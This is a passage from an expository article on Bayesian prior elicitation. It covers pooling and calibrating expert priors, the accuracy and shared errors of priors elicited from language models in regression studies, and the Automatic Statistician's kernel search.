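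Mikkola and colleagues suggest three reasons why elicitation remains rare, and consider them about equally important. The first is technical. Most methods suit one type of model or one parameter at a time, but the joint prior determines the predictions, as the logistic regression with 100 inputs showed. A standard multivariate method needs 210 numbers to describe how 20 parameters vary together, which is too many to ask of an expert. The second reason is practical, since someone building a model in Stan cannot open an elicitation tool from inside it. The third is that there are no famous successes to persuade anyone to pay for better tools, and such a success is unlikely without them. Mikkola and colleagues admit that direct evidence does not support every part of this diagnosis, which draws partly on their contact with users of Stan and PyMC.

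### Pooling several experts' priors

If experts cannot meet or cannot agree, an analyst can combine their distributions by formula. For two experts with densities p₁ and p₂ and weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, the linear pool is a weighted average of the densities, and the logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average, rescaled to integrate to 1:

linear: p(θ) = w₁ p₁(θ) + w₂ p₂(θ)

logarithmic: p(θ) ∝ p₁(θ)^w₁ × p₂(θ)^w₂

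Suppose one cardiologist's prior for the drug is normal with mean 5 and variance 9, and a colleague's is normal with mean 1 and the same variance. With equal weights, both pools have a mean of 3. The linear pool's variance is 13, because it adds the squared distance of each mean from 3, which is 4, to the experts' variance of 9. The logarithmic pool averages the precisions (1 divided by the variance), and since both are 1/9, the variance stays at 9. An analyst could also multiply the densities without weights, as if each cardiologist had contributed a separate dataset. The precisions then add up to 2/9, and the variance falls to 4.5.

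| Rule | Variance | 90% interval | Probability that the drug raises blood pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 13 | −2.9 to 8.9 | 21% |
| Logarithmic pool | 9 | −1.9 to 7.9 | 16% |
| Product of densities | 4.5 | −0.5 to 6.5 | 8% |

The rules make different assumptions about how the two experts' knowledge is related. Multiplying the densities is right if the experts have seen separate evidence, but if both have read the same three papers, it counts those papers twice. The equally weighted logarithmic pool gives each expert's information half weight, which makes sense if they draw on the same evidence. The linear pool assumes that one expert is right but the analyst does not know which, so disagreement widens the combined prior.

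Experts seem to share many of their errors. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) examines a study in which 20 experts on ice sheets answered 16 questions with known answers, and records where the truth fell within each expert's distribution. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in that position, and differences between experts explained 2%. Independent errors would largely have averaged out over the 20 experts, leaving differences between questions to explain only about 5%. Multiplying these experts' densities would have produced far too much confidence.

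Both pools can also give results that no expert believes. If the cardiologists' variances were 1 instead of 9, the logarithmic pool would put 68% of its probability between 2 and 4, where each cardiologist would put 16%. The logarithmic pool also lets any one expert rule out a value by giving it zero probability. The linear pool can have two peaks. In the motor neurone study, it implied that the new test would probably detect about 80% or nearly 100% of certain patients but was unlikely to detect 90%, which made no medical sense.

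Averaging the experts' medians and interval endpoints is simpler than averaging their distributions, but usually worse. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the averaged interval is 5 to 6, which is as narrow as the originals but doesn't overlap them. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes a case in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200.

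### How well calibrated experts are

People's 90% intervals typically contain the truth about half the time, according to McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*. They asked information technology professionals and students about the industry and about the students' university. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth, so they must also have been narrower to miss as often. Language models are overconfident too. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), no model's 95% intervals contained the truth more than 44% of the time.

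Roger Cooke's method, also called the classical model, measures this weakness and uses the result to weight the experts. Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers about ten calibration questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. An expert usually gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each question. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, illustrate the scoring with an expert whose 90% intervals miss three answers out of ten. A perfectly calibrated expert would miss one on average, and would miss three or more with probability 0.07. The probability of five or more misses is 0.002. The actual accuracy score is a probability of this kind, based on how many answers fall between each pair of neighbouring percentiles. The method multiplies it by a score for narrowness to give the expert's weight in a linear pool. Experts below a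 cutoff get no weight.

Most experts score badly on accuracy. Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 studies in which only 87 of about 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Cooke and colleagues later extended the data to 49 studies and 530 experts and found much the same result. The experts were established specialists answering questions in their own fields, often in studies that governments used.

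One such study estimated what invasive species arriving by ship cost the Great Lakes. The nine experts' accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. Weighting the experts equally gave a combined score of 0.044. Cooke's method gave weight to only two experts and scored 0.928, on the same questions used to set the weights. The two methods produced similar median estimates, but equal weighting made the intervals 34% wider on average.

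For a fairer test, Cooke and colleagues used about 80% of the calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to score them. Performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Their average accuracy was a little lower, 0.43 against 0.54, so the advantage came from narrower distributions. Cooke and colleagues also randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members. If differences between experts were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Some experts are better than others at judging their own uncertainty, although ten questions may not reliably identify them.

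The motor neurone study shows that a few questions can greatly change an expert's weight. One of the three specialists got a weight of zero, largely because of four questions that asked for a number of patients per 100,000 instead of a percentage. Without those questions, that specialist would have had the largest weight, 0.45. The specialists had answered alone, from written instructions, and according to the 2025 review of clinical trials, experts often use the wrong scale when no statistician is there to help. When the group discussed the four questions, this specialist's answers moved closer to the others'.

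Williams and colleagues scored the methods on ten calibration questions, using a logarithmic score for which lower is better. The agreed SHELF distributions scored 34.9, Cooke's weights 36.3, equal weights 37.3, and the best single expert 40.2. Cooke's weights gave the most accurate medians. SHELF had an advantage because the experts had already answered the same questions once and discussed those answers before agreeing on new ones. With only three experts and ten questions, the firmest result is that combining experts helped and the choice of method mattered less.

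### How much experts' priors differ

If two experts give different priors, the choice of expert could decide the conclusion. In *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022) asked six psychologists at the University of Amsterdam what a small-to-medium effect looks like in their field. Each psychologist placed virtual chips on a grid, with more chips on more plausible values, and then adjusted the curve fitted to them. For the difference between two groups, the psychologists' most likely values ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations.

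Stefan and colleagues then used each prior to reanalyse 855 published t-tests and 855 published correlations. For each test they computed a Bayes factor comparing an effect with no effect. For most pairs of priors, the Bayes factors favoured the same hypothesis in over 90% of the tests. The lowest agreement, 77.5%, involved the prior of a social psychologist who expected effects close to zero. Agreement was lower on whether the evidence was strong, meaning a Bayes factor above 10 or below 1/10, and was only 47% for some pairs. No test gave strong evidence for an effect under one prior and strong evidence against it under another.

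This is reassuring for psychologists who mainly want to know which hypothesis the data favour. But the design limited how far the experts could disagree, since all six had to assume that a small to medium positive effect existed. They might disagree more about one particular treatment. In *Expert Elicitation for Latent Growth Curve Models*, 14 psychologists and nurses gave quite different distributions for the course of traumatic stress in children with burns.

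Stefan and colleagues' results also weaken the case for elicitation in studies like these. A standard default prior usually favoured the same hypothesis as the experts' priors, and even the social psychologist's prior matched it in at least 79.4% of the tests. A researcher who only needed to know which hypothesis the evidence favoured could often have skipped the interviews.

### When elicitation is worth the time

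Drug companies such as GlaxoSmithKline and Novartis use SHELF or similar methods to judge a treatment's chance of success. *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025) names the demand on busy specialists' time as the main drawback. Cooke and colleagues found that most of the effort usually goes into writing clear questions, and that analysts who understand the method well enough to explain it are hard to find. Williams and colleagues had to move the private judgements online because their three specialists could not spare time for a full meeting.

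We can express the information in an elicited prior as an equivalent number of patients. If responses to the blood pressure drug have a standard deviation of 10, the average response of n patients has a variance of 100/n. The cardiologist's original prior had a variance of 8.8, so it carried about as much information as data from 11 patients. But this assumes that she is well calibrated. If her 90% intervals contain the truth only half the time, as McKenzie and colleagues found to be typical, her standard deviation should be 2.4 times as large, and her prior carries about as much information as data from two patients.

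Calibration questions and group discussion are worth some of the experts' time, because a badly calibrated prior can be worse than a vague default. Even a prior as informative as data from the full 11 patients would hardly justify a meeting for a trial with 5,000 patients, but it matters more in the rare childhood disease, where a consultant who sees one case every two years would need 22 years to see 11 patients.

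## Eliciting a prior from a language model

A language model can answer the questions in an elicitation within minutes, and its training text probably includes much of the published evidence that organisers would collect in a dossier for human experts. Since 2024 researchers have asked language models for priors directly, mostly for regressions with few observations, where the prior matters most. The answers seem to be informative about which variables matter and the direction of their effects, but the stated uncertainty is unreliable and asking again adds almost no information.

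### The procedure

Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, use a typical prompt that tells the language model to act as an expert statistician, describes the dataset in a few lines, and lists the features (the predictor variables) with a short explanation of each. Every variable has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a coefficient of 0.3 means that the outcome rises by 0.3 standard deviations when the feature rises by one standard deviation and the other features stay the same. The language model is not given the data. For each coefficient it returns a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason, then repeats the numbers in a machine-readable format. In a regression for house prices, it might give floor area a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the software would use a normal prior with those values.

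A language model's answers vary from one call to the next, so most methods combine the answers from several calls. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) used a language model to rewrite each of the two parts of the prompt ten times. The 100 combinations gave 100 normal distributions for each coefficient. The prior is a weighted average of the 100 densities, which is the linear pool that analysts also use for human experts. Zou and Liu summarise such a pool by a single normal distribution. Its mean is the average of the means, and its variance is the average of the variances plus the variance of the means.

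A language model can also translate an analyst's own beliefs into distributions. In *LLM-BI*, Huang (2025) described beliefs about a regression line in words, and the model returned, among other things, a normal prior for the slope with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. A second call could return something different. With 100 data points, the posterior was nearly the same as under priors written by a person, but this is a weak test because almost any reasonable prior would have given a similar result.

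### The first results

Selby, Iwashita and colleagues (2024), in *Had enough of experts?*, appear to have been the first to ask language models for the parameters of a prior. They had the language model write a description of a suitable expert and then play that role. One of their experiments repeated the questions that Stefan and colleagues had put to six psychologists in Amsterdam. For the difference between two groups, most language models gave priors centred on 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, and GPT-4's were centred on about 0.5, all within the psychologists' range. For correlations, the language models' priors had little in common with the psychologists'. Several language models returned a "bathtub" curve, which is high at both ends of the scale and low in the middle.

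Their other experiments were less encouraging. They asked language models for the typical December temperature and rainfall in 25 cities, and counted how many observations a simple statistical model needed before it predicted better than the prior. In many cases it needed only two, the smallest number from which one can calculate a standard deviation. On 25 invented tasks about proportions, one small model sometimes returned a Beta prior with the weight of 1,000 or more observations. The priors differed more between language models than between tasks, so an analyst's choice of language model affects the prior.

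Capstick and colleagues tested whether elicited priors improve predictions. Their main application was detecting urinary tract infections in people with dementia, using sensors in the home. Each label required a urine sample and a clinician, and the dataset had only 371 labelled days from 78 people. A logistic regression with priors from a language model reached its best accuracy after about 15 labels, 220 days earlier in the study than with a standard normal prior on every coefficient. The data were private, so the language models could not have memorised them.

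The standard normal prior was their only conventional competitor, and later work suggests that it was too easy to beat. Like them, Zou and Liu used a public dataset on the progression of diabetes, with ten features. Zou and Liu trained on 20 patients and measured the root mean squared error on others. The error was 0.972 with the standard normal prior, 0.846 with a prior from Claude Opus 4.7, and 0.852 with a prior centred on zero whose standard deviation was estimated from the data. Nearly all of Claude's 13% improvement over the standard normal prior therefore came from pulling the coefficients closer to zero, which requires no knowledge of diabetes. The 220 days might shrink in the same way against a better competitor.

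Capstick and colleagues also found that the prior elicited from a language model can differ from the one implied by its predictions. They gave GPT-3.5 made-up feature values, asked it to predict the outcomes, and worked out which coefficients would produce those predictions. The coefficients were often close to zero and did not match the elicited prior. Eliciting a prior from a person assumes that the person has a fairly stable belief to measure, and this assumption seems less reliable for a language model.

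### How reliable the stated uncertainty is

For *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor and colleagues asked eleven language models 400 questions about population statistics on personality, health and jobs, such as the percentage of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. They calculated the answers from raw data and chose figures that do not appear word for word in published sources. Each model gave an estimate and a 95% interval, and the researchers ran it at low, medium and high reasoning effort where possible.

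The intervals contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the language model and the effort setting. People are overconfident too, but usually less so. Larger language models did better, with coverage of 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy or coverage. Some comparisons are hard to interpret because the language models could decline to answer. Gemini 3 Pro looked best at low effort, where it skipped about a fifth of the questions, apparently the harder ones.

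The answers also tended to be too low on an American health survey, where the median answer was 18% and the median true value was 40%. An analyst who used such answers as priors would start by treating common conditions as rare.

Web search made the estimates worse overall in a small trial with four language models. The median error rose by 140% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, while GPT-5.2's estimates may have improved. Search may have made the estimates worse because it could find only figures related to the ones in the questions. With 25 questions per dataset, the trial is too small to settle whether search helps elicitation in general.

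Hobor and colleagues used conformal prediction to correct the intervals afterwards. They set aside 30% of the questions, divided each error by the width of the stated interval, and found roughly the 95th percentile of these ratios. They used this value to rescale the remaining intervals, which brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. The value was usually between 2 and 5. The paper describes this as widening the intervals by that factor, but each new interval extends that many original widths on each side of the estimate, so it is usually 4 to 10 times as wide.

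The correction needs at least 15 questions with known answers for each language model and topic, much as Cooke's method needs calibration questions for human experts. The true values of regression coefficients are seldom known, and one correction might not suit every coefficient. Zou and Liu compared elicited intervals with the coefficients from the full datasets. The 95% intervals from Claude Opus 4.7 contained all ten coefficients for diabetes but only four of ten for breast cancer. Those from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, contained nine for diabetes and one for breast cancer.

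### When an informative prior helps

A prior can have the wrong mean and still improve the estimate, as long as it is not too confident. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and there are n observations. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise, t the standard deviation of the prior for one coefficient, and d the distance between the prior mean and the true coefficient. The posterior mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the least-squares estimate, with a weight on the prior mean of

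w = s² / (s² + n t²)

The prior mean contributes a bias of w × d. The least-squares estimate has a variance of s²/n, so it contributes a variance of (1 − w)² s²/n. The expected squared error is therefore

w² d² + (1 − w)² s²/n

With a flat prior, w is 0 and the expected squared error is s²/n. Setting the two errors equal and simplifying shows that the informative prior does at least as well when n(d² − 2t²) ≤ s². If d is less than about 1.4 times t, this holds for every sample size. Otherwise it holds up to

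n = s² / (d² − 2t²)

With s = 1, d = 0.5 and t = 0.3, this is 1/(0.25 − 0.18) = 14.3, so the prior helps with up to 14 observations and hurts with 15 or more. With 20 observations, the expected squared error is only 5% higher than under a flat prior. Overconfidence makes the harm start sooner and grow larger. If the language model had given the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.1, the prior would stop helping after 4 observations, and with 20 the expected squared error would be 3.5 times as large as under a flat prior. An analyst can't calculate the crossover in a real problem, because d depends on the unknown coefficient.

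The flat prior is also an easy baseline to beat. The elicited prior beats a zero-centred prior with the same standard deviation only if its mean is closer to the true coefficient than zero is. If the true coefficient is 0.2, an elicited prior with a mean of 0.5 does worse than the zero-centred prior.

### Comparison with the best classical priors

Zou and Liu therefore compared elicited priors with several priors centred on zero, including ones whose standard deviations came from the data. They used 100 random splits of each dataset. The table shows the root mean squared error on held-out data after training on 20 observations.

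| Data | Standard normal prior | Best prior centred on zero | Elicited prior | Change from the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.125 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California housing, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes | 0.972 | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California housing, real | 2.193 | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

The elicited priors came from Claude Opus 4.7, except for New York, where only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite supplied them. The New York result is the clearest success, but the improvement fell to 3.4% with 35 observations and 2.2% with 50, and had disappeared by 100. Even with 20 observations, it disappeared when Zou and Liu left out test houses unlike those in the training data. However, the elicited prior's coefficient error was 25% lower than the best competitor's.

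The large loss on the real California data came from a few extreme test points. But on the other points, the elicited prior had the lowest error, 0.686 against 0.705 for the standard normal. An analyst's choice of prior for these data should depend on how much the extreme cases matter.

Four datasets are too few to show how often elicitation helps, so Zou and Liu wrote a selection rule before looking for more data and used it to find 18 further problems. With 20 observations, the elicited prior clearly beat the best classical competitor on six of them, by 1.7% to 7.4%. On eight, it ranged from 1.2% better to 3.7% worse. On the other four, it was 8.8% to 57% worse. Two of these four, including the worst, used artificial data whose descriptions did not match how the data were generated, so a language model could hardly have done well on them.

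These results come mostly from one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which supplied the priors for all 18 external problems and most of the other tests. Claude Opus 4.7 answered three times on each of five datasets. On the breast cancer data, Claude's prior improved the predictions and Gemini's made them worse. On the partly simulated California data, a newer Gemini model gave means much closer to the truth, at a distance of 0.67 instead of 1.10. These differences, and the effect of model size on interval coverage, suggest that stronger models may do better than the external test indicates. The datasets were small, well-documented tables with 4 to 10 named features, so the results are weak evidence about larger problems.

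### Memorised data

If a language model has memorised the dataset, its prior includes the observations, so the analysis uses them twice. Memorisation would also improve the model's benchmark results but wouldn't help with new data. Memorisation is a realistic concern. When Selby and colleagues showed language models a single row from each of 11 datasets, without column names, GPT-3.5 identified six.

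When Zou and Liu hid the feature names, Claude Opus 4.7 returned a standard normal prior for every coefficient on every attempt, and Gemini returned means at or near zero. The useful information therefore came from the names, but these could prompt either memory of the dataset or general knowledge of the subject. When Zou and Liu told Gemini not to answer zero, its answers followed a fixed pattern in which the first coefficient was positive, the second usually negative and the third usually positive. The signs were right 52% of the time. Requiring an informative prior can therefore produce one that is unrelated to the problem.

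The New York data address memorisation more directly. They consist of 1,434 house sales from 20 May to 30 June 2026, after the language model's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised them. It could still have learned from older sales that larger houses cost more, but a prior should contain that kind of knowledge.

In another test on the same data, Zou and Liu gave the columns neutral names and attached the descriptions to the wrong columns. The elicited priors followed the descriptions in all 20 shuffles. On 28 problems they then kept the original column names and shuffled only the descriptions. In 17 of these the prior hardly changed, so informative names apparently outweighed the descriptions. Where the names were uninformative, such as X1 to X8 in a dataset on the energy use of buildings, the priors followed the wrong descriptions. At worst, this raised the prediction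 error to 53% above that of the standard normal prior, and an ordinary labelling mistake could have the same effect.

Zou and Liu also wrote three new problems based on known formulas, one of them about the loss of pressure along a pipe. The prompt described the setting but not the formula. The elicited means correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 with the correct coefficients, every relevant feature had the right sign, and every irrelevant one had a mean of exactly zero. The sizes of the elicited coefficients were less accurate. Since the correct coefficients depended on ranges that Zou and Liu had chosen, the language model must have worked them out from general knowledge.

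### Why 20 answers are worth about one

Averaging many answers removes errors only if the errors differ, and in Zou and Liu's tests they differed little. The average correlation between the errors of two answers was 0.92 to 0.99, whether the prompt was repeated or rephrased. It was 0.89 to 0.99 when one answer came from Claude and the other from Gemini, which are made by different companies.

If each answer has an error variance of v and the errors of any two answers have correlation r, the average of K answers has an error variance of

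v × [r + (1 − r)/K]

With r = 0.95 and K = 20, the variance of the average is about 0.95v, so 20 answers are worth about 1.05 independent ones. Consistent with this, the distance between the elicited means and the true coefficients for diabetes was 0.72 both with one answer and with the average of 20. Rephrasing the prompt in the style of AutoElicit did not reliably help either. The average over 20 rephrasings was slightly closer to the true coefficients for diabetes but further from them for the two housing datasets.

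Treating the answers as separate evidence makes the prior too narrow. Suppose the true coefficient is 0, and 20 answers all give it a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. One answer implies a 90% interval from −0.03 to 0.63, which includes 0. Multiplying the 20 densities divides the standard deviation by √20, so the interval becomes 0.23 to 0.37. This interval excludes 0, and more such answers would narrow it further. Averaging the densities leaves the original interval unchanged, so AutoElicit's mixture doesn't have this problem.

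As Zou and Liu multiplied more answers together, up to 20, the coverage of nominal 90% intervals on the diabetes data fell from 76% to 10%. In *LLM-Prior*, Huang (2025) proposes logarithmic pooling to combine the priors of several language model agents. This avoids counting the same evidence repeatedly only if the weights add up to 1.

Human experts also share errors, but the experts in the ice-sheet study did so less strongly than the language models. An organiser can also look for experts with different training and experience, whereas choosing language models from different companies provided little of this diversity.

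### Effects reported one feature at a time

Much of the shared error arose because the language models mostly returned marginal effects instead of partial effects. A coefficient in a regression with several features is a partial effect, meaning the change in the outcome when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. Marginal effects describe how the outcome changes with one feature when the others are free to change with it.

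Suppose floor area and the number of bedrooms have a correlation of 0.8 across houses, and their partial effects on price are 0.6 and −0.1. Among houses of the same size, extra bedrooms slightly lower the price, perhaps because the rooms are smaller. The marginal effect of bedrooms is

−0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.38

because houses with more bedrooms are usually larger. A prior centred on 0.38 describes the housing market correctly but has the wrong sign for this regression.

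On the diabetes data, the elicited means correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the marginal effects, but only at 0.44 to 0.61 with the partial effects. On the partly simulated California data, the difference between marginal and partial effects accounted for about 97% of the squared error. This may be partly due to the prompts. In a sample prompt, Capstick and colleagues ask for a mean based on "the correlation between each feature and target", which is a marginal quantity. But when Zou and Liu asked explicitly for partial effects and supplied all the correlations between features, the answers for the real California data hardly changed.

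Converting the marginal effects by algebra also failed, making the predictions worse on every dataset. One likely reason is rounding, since almost all the elicited means were multiples of 0.05. In the housing example, the exact marginal effects are 0.52 and 0.38. If a language model rounds them to 0.50 and 0.40, the conversion gives partial effects of 0.5 and 0 instead of 0.6 and −0.1. An error of 0.02 in each answer becomes an error of 0.1 in each coefficient, and stronger correlations between features would magnify the error further.

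Marginal effects can still be useful when data are scarce. When Zou and Liu estimated them from the 20 training observations and used the estimates as prior means, errors were 7% to 13% higher than with the elicited means. On three of the four datasets, the elicited means did about as well as the true marginal effects from the full dataset would have. A person asked for a regression coefficient might make the same mistake, but Zou and Liu did not test human experts.

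### Letting the data set the prior's width

Since the means contain some information and the stated standard deviations are unreliable, an analyst can keep the former and replace the latter. Zou and Liu choose the prior's standard deviation t to maximise the marginal likelihood. For uncorrelated features this has a simple solution:

t² = (average squared gap between the least-squares estimates and the prior means) − s²/n

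with t² set to zero if the result is negative. Noise alone would produce an average squared gap of s²/n even if every prior mean were correct, and any excess suggests that the means are wrong.

With s = 1 and n = 20, noise accounts for 0.05 of the average squared gap. If that average is 0.06, t² is 0.01 and the prior mean gets 83% of the weight. If it is 0.30, t² is 0.25 and the prior mean gets 17%. With at least five uncorrelated features, this method has a lower total expected squared error than a flat prior, whatever the true coefficients are. It is not guaranteed to do better than a sensible prior centred on zero.

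Zou and Liu tested the method on simulated yes-or-no outcomes with randomly drawn coefficients, so the elicited means were mostly wrong. With the language model's own standard deviations, the log loss (the negative of the log predictive density, so lower is better) was 0.095 higher than under a standard normal prior. With standard deviations from the data, it was 0.023 higher. This fourfold reduction depends on the prior used for comparison. The prior with standard deviations from the data was not measurably worse than a wider normal prior with variance 4.

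This protection slightly reduces accuracy when the elicited means are good. On the three datasets where they were, the language model's own standard deviations gave errors 0.5% to 2.5% lower than those estimated from the data. The intervals are also less reliable, because the method estimates the prior's width from the same few observations and then treats it as known. After the adjustment, nominal 90% intervals contained between 33% and 71% of the coefficients, while those from the standard normal prior contained 90% to 94%. The method is probably a poor choice for an analyst who mainly wants intervals with accurate coverage of the coefficients.

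A robust mixture combines the adjusted prior with a vague one and lets the data determine the weight of each. It reduced the harm in the simulation to 0.010. On the external problems, its error was never more than 7.5% above that of the best of three fixed policies (always using the mixture, the elicited prior or the standard normal). Zou and Liu also tried a rule that accepts the elicited prior outright when its means are closer to a rough estimate than zero is. On an air-quality dataset, this rule accepted the prior in every split, although the prior's error was 17.5% above the best competitor's. Adjusting the prior's width reduced the excess to 4.3%.

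### Survival after radiotherapy for glioblastoma

In *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses*, Evans, Felland and colleagues (2025) used chatbots to supply priors for an analysis of data from 28 adults with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. Eight received conventional radiotherapy and 20 received fewer but larger doses. They estimated the hazard ratio, which is the death rate in the second group divided by the rate in the first.

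Evans and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to act as a radiation oncologist, review the published trials and propose an informative prior. A real radiation oncologist judged all three priors sensible. Evans and colleagues reported that the priors led to nearly the same result, a hazard ratio of about 2.7 with a 97% to 98% probability of being above 1. They concluded that chatbots were preferable to expert elicitation for this analysis.

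Their published numbers do not support this. On the logarithmic scale, the three priors had standard deviations of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.09, but all three reported posteriors had a standard deviation of about 0.57. In this model, data can only make a normal prior narrower, so the software apparently never applied the informative priors. The result under a very vague prior, which they also reported, shows roughly what the data say alone. Combining it with each informative prior by a normal approximation gives quite different answers:

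| Chatbot | Prior median and 95% interval | Reported hazard ratio | Approximate hazard ratio with the prior applied | Approximate probability that it is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.54 (0.85 to 2.77) | 2.74 | 1.7 | 98% |
| Gemini | 1.10 (0.77 to 1.57) | 2.68 | 1.2 | 85% |
| Grok | 1.07 (0.89 to 1.28) | 2.71 | 1.1 | 85% |

With only 28 patients, the choice of chatbot would have decided whether the larger doses looked clearly worse. The chatbots did not really agree, and their agreement would have been weak evidence anyway, because they presumably drew on the same trials. Evans and colleagues saw it as an advantage, since three human experts would rarely agree so closely. The oncologist could judge whether the priors were medically plausible but had no reason to compare their widths with those of the posteriors. That comparison required someone with statistical knowledge, or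 a program that someone had told to make it.

### What a person has to judge

In the glioblastoma analysis, the oncologist reviewed finished priors instead of answering questions from scratch. This saves time and works well for a single hazard ratio, which an oncologist can compare with published trials. But the reviewer may anchor on the chatbot's number. To guard against this, the reviewer could give an estimate before seeing the chatbot's, which would take only a few more minutes.

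Experts can also describe what they know in words before the language model proposes any numbers. Capstick and colleagues added three sentences to their prompt, stating that people with a urinary infection are more likely to have had one before, to wake more at night and to use the bathroom more. The priors for the three coefficients moved in the right direction. Accuracy improved only slightly, mostly because GPT-3.5 had already given these effects the right sign.

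When several features are correlated, the reviewer also has to know which effect each number describes. Someone who knows the housing market would probably accept 0.38 for bedrooms because houses with more bedrooms cost more, but a statistician would have to ask whether an extra bedroom raises the price of a house of a given size. The language model's one-sentence reasons may help show which effect it reported, but Zou and Liu stored them without testing whether they were informative.

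Comparing the prior with the data can't replace this review when both have the same fault. Zou and Liu give the example of a prior that reflects past discrimination in housing, health or finance. If the data reflect the same discrimination, the two will agree, and a method that weights the prior by its agreement with the data will give it more weight.

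## Automated search for a model

The oncologist who reviewed the chatbots' priors for a hazard ratio worked within a survival model that somebody else had chosen. Statisticians call this choice model specification. It covers which variables to include, what shape their relationships take, how observations scatter around predictions, and which groups share a distribution.

Specifying a model involves proposing a set of candidates and choosing among them. Ten possible predictors give 1,024 linear regressions, and a computer can fit and score all of them in seconds. But if the true relationship is a curve, or if the variable that matters is not among the ten, the search still returns one of those 1,024 regressions. The Automatic Statistician, a well-known system from before language models, automated the choice from a set its designers had defined. Since 2024, several systems have used a language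 model to write the candidates as well.

### The Automatic Statistician

The Automatic Statistician searches for a model of a series of measurements over time and produces a report in plain English with graphs. Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014) presented it in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*. The same five people had published the search method a year earlier in *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search* (Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues, 2013).

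The 2014 system's models are Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole curves. A formula called a kernel gives the correlation between the curve's values at any two times. If the correlation fades as the times move apart, the curve is smooth, and if it returns to its maximum every 12 months, the curve has a yearly cycle. The system has five base kernels, for noise, constants, straight lines, smooth curves and periodic curves.

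The system adds and multiplies kernels. Adding two kernels gives the sum of two independent curves, such as a trend plus a seasonal pattern. Multiplying a periodic kernel by a linear one makes the seasonal pattern grow steadily, and multiplying it by a smooth one makes the pattern slowly change shape.

The search starts from pure noise. In each round, the software tries every change that the rules allow to the current kernel, fits each candidate's parameters, and keeps the candidate with the best score. The score is the Bayesian information criterion,

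BIC = −2 log p(y | M) + k log n

where p(y | M) is the marginal likelihood of model M at its best-fitting kernel parameters, k is the number of those parameters, and n is the number of observations. Lower is better. With 144 monthly observations, an extra parameter has to multiply the marginal likelihood by more than 12, the square root of 144, to be worth including. When Lloyd and colleagues removed the penalty, the search overfitted.

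The search is greedy, meaning it never goes back to a runner-up. *The Automatic Statistician* (Steinruecken, Smith and colleagues, 2019) notes that it can therefore miss the best model. It stops when no new candidate improves the score or when it reaches a preset number of rounds.

Slides by Duvenaud and colleagues follow one search, apparently on the carbon dioxide record from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The 2013 version also had a "rational quadratic" kernel, for curves that vary on several time scales at once. This kernel won the first round, but a smooth curve alone forecast poorly. The second round had 11 candidates, since the software could add or multiply by any of the four base kernels or swap in one of the other three. The winner added a periodic kernel, which gave the model a trend plus a seasonal pattern. In the third round the search let the seasonal pattern change slowly over time,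 and in the fourth it added another smooth trend. A standard textbook builds a model for this record by hand over four pages, and the search found the same main components.

The report describes each component in words. For monthly airline passenger numbers, it begins with a linear increase, which explains 85.4% of the variation. It then adds a yearly cycle that grows over time, which raises this to 98.5% and cuts the average prediction error from 34.0 to 12.4. The report lists components in order of how much they reduce the error, which may differ from the order the search found them.

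### What the designers had already decided

Between 1645 and 1715 there were hardly any sunspots, and the sun's estimated output barely varied. No model in the 2013 set could describe this flat stretch compactly. The 2013 search found the solar cycle but gave very uncertain forecasts. For the 2014 version, the designers added changepoints, which switch from one kernel to another at some date, and the new report included a constant that applied from 1643 to 1716. The search could not have invented changepoints, so people had to see what was missing and extend the set.

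The designers also dropped the rational quadratic kernel because it mixed long trends with short fluctuations, which made its components hard to describe in the report. Steinruecken and colleagues acknowledge that allowing only models that can be described in simple words may reduce accuracy. Lloyd and colleagues also added search moves based on their experience of how searches usually went.

These choices worked well for many series. Lloyd and colleagues fitted several methods to the first 90% of each of 13 series, forecast the rest, and compared each method's error with the lowest any method achieved on that series. The median error was 7% above the lowest for the more accurate of their two versions of the Automatic Statistician, and over three times the lowest for linear regression. On three series, however, the Automatic Statistician's error was about three times the lowest. The system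 was also slow because, as Kim and Teh (2018) explain in *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician*, its computing time grows with the cube of the number of observations, so doubling the data increases the time eightfold. This limited the system to small datasets, mostly single time series.

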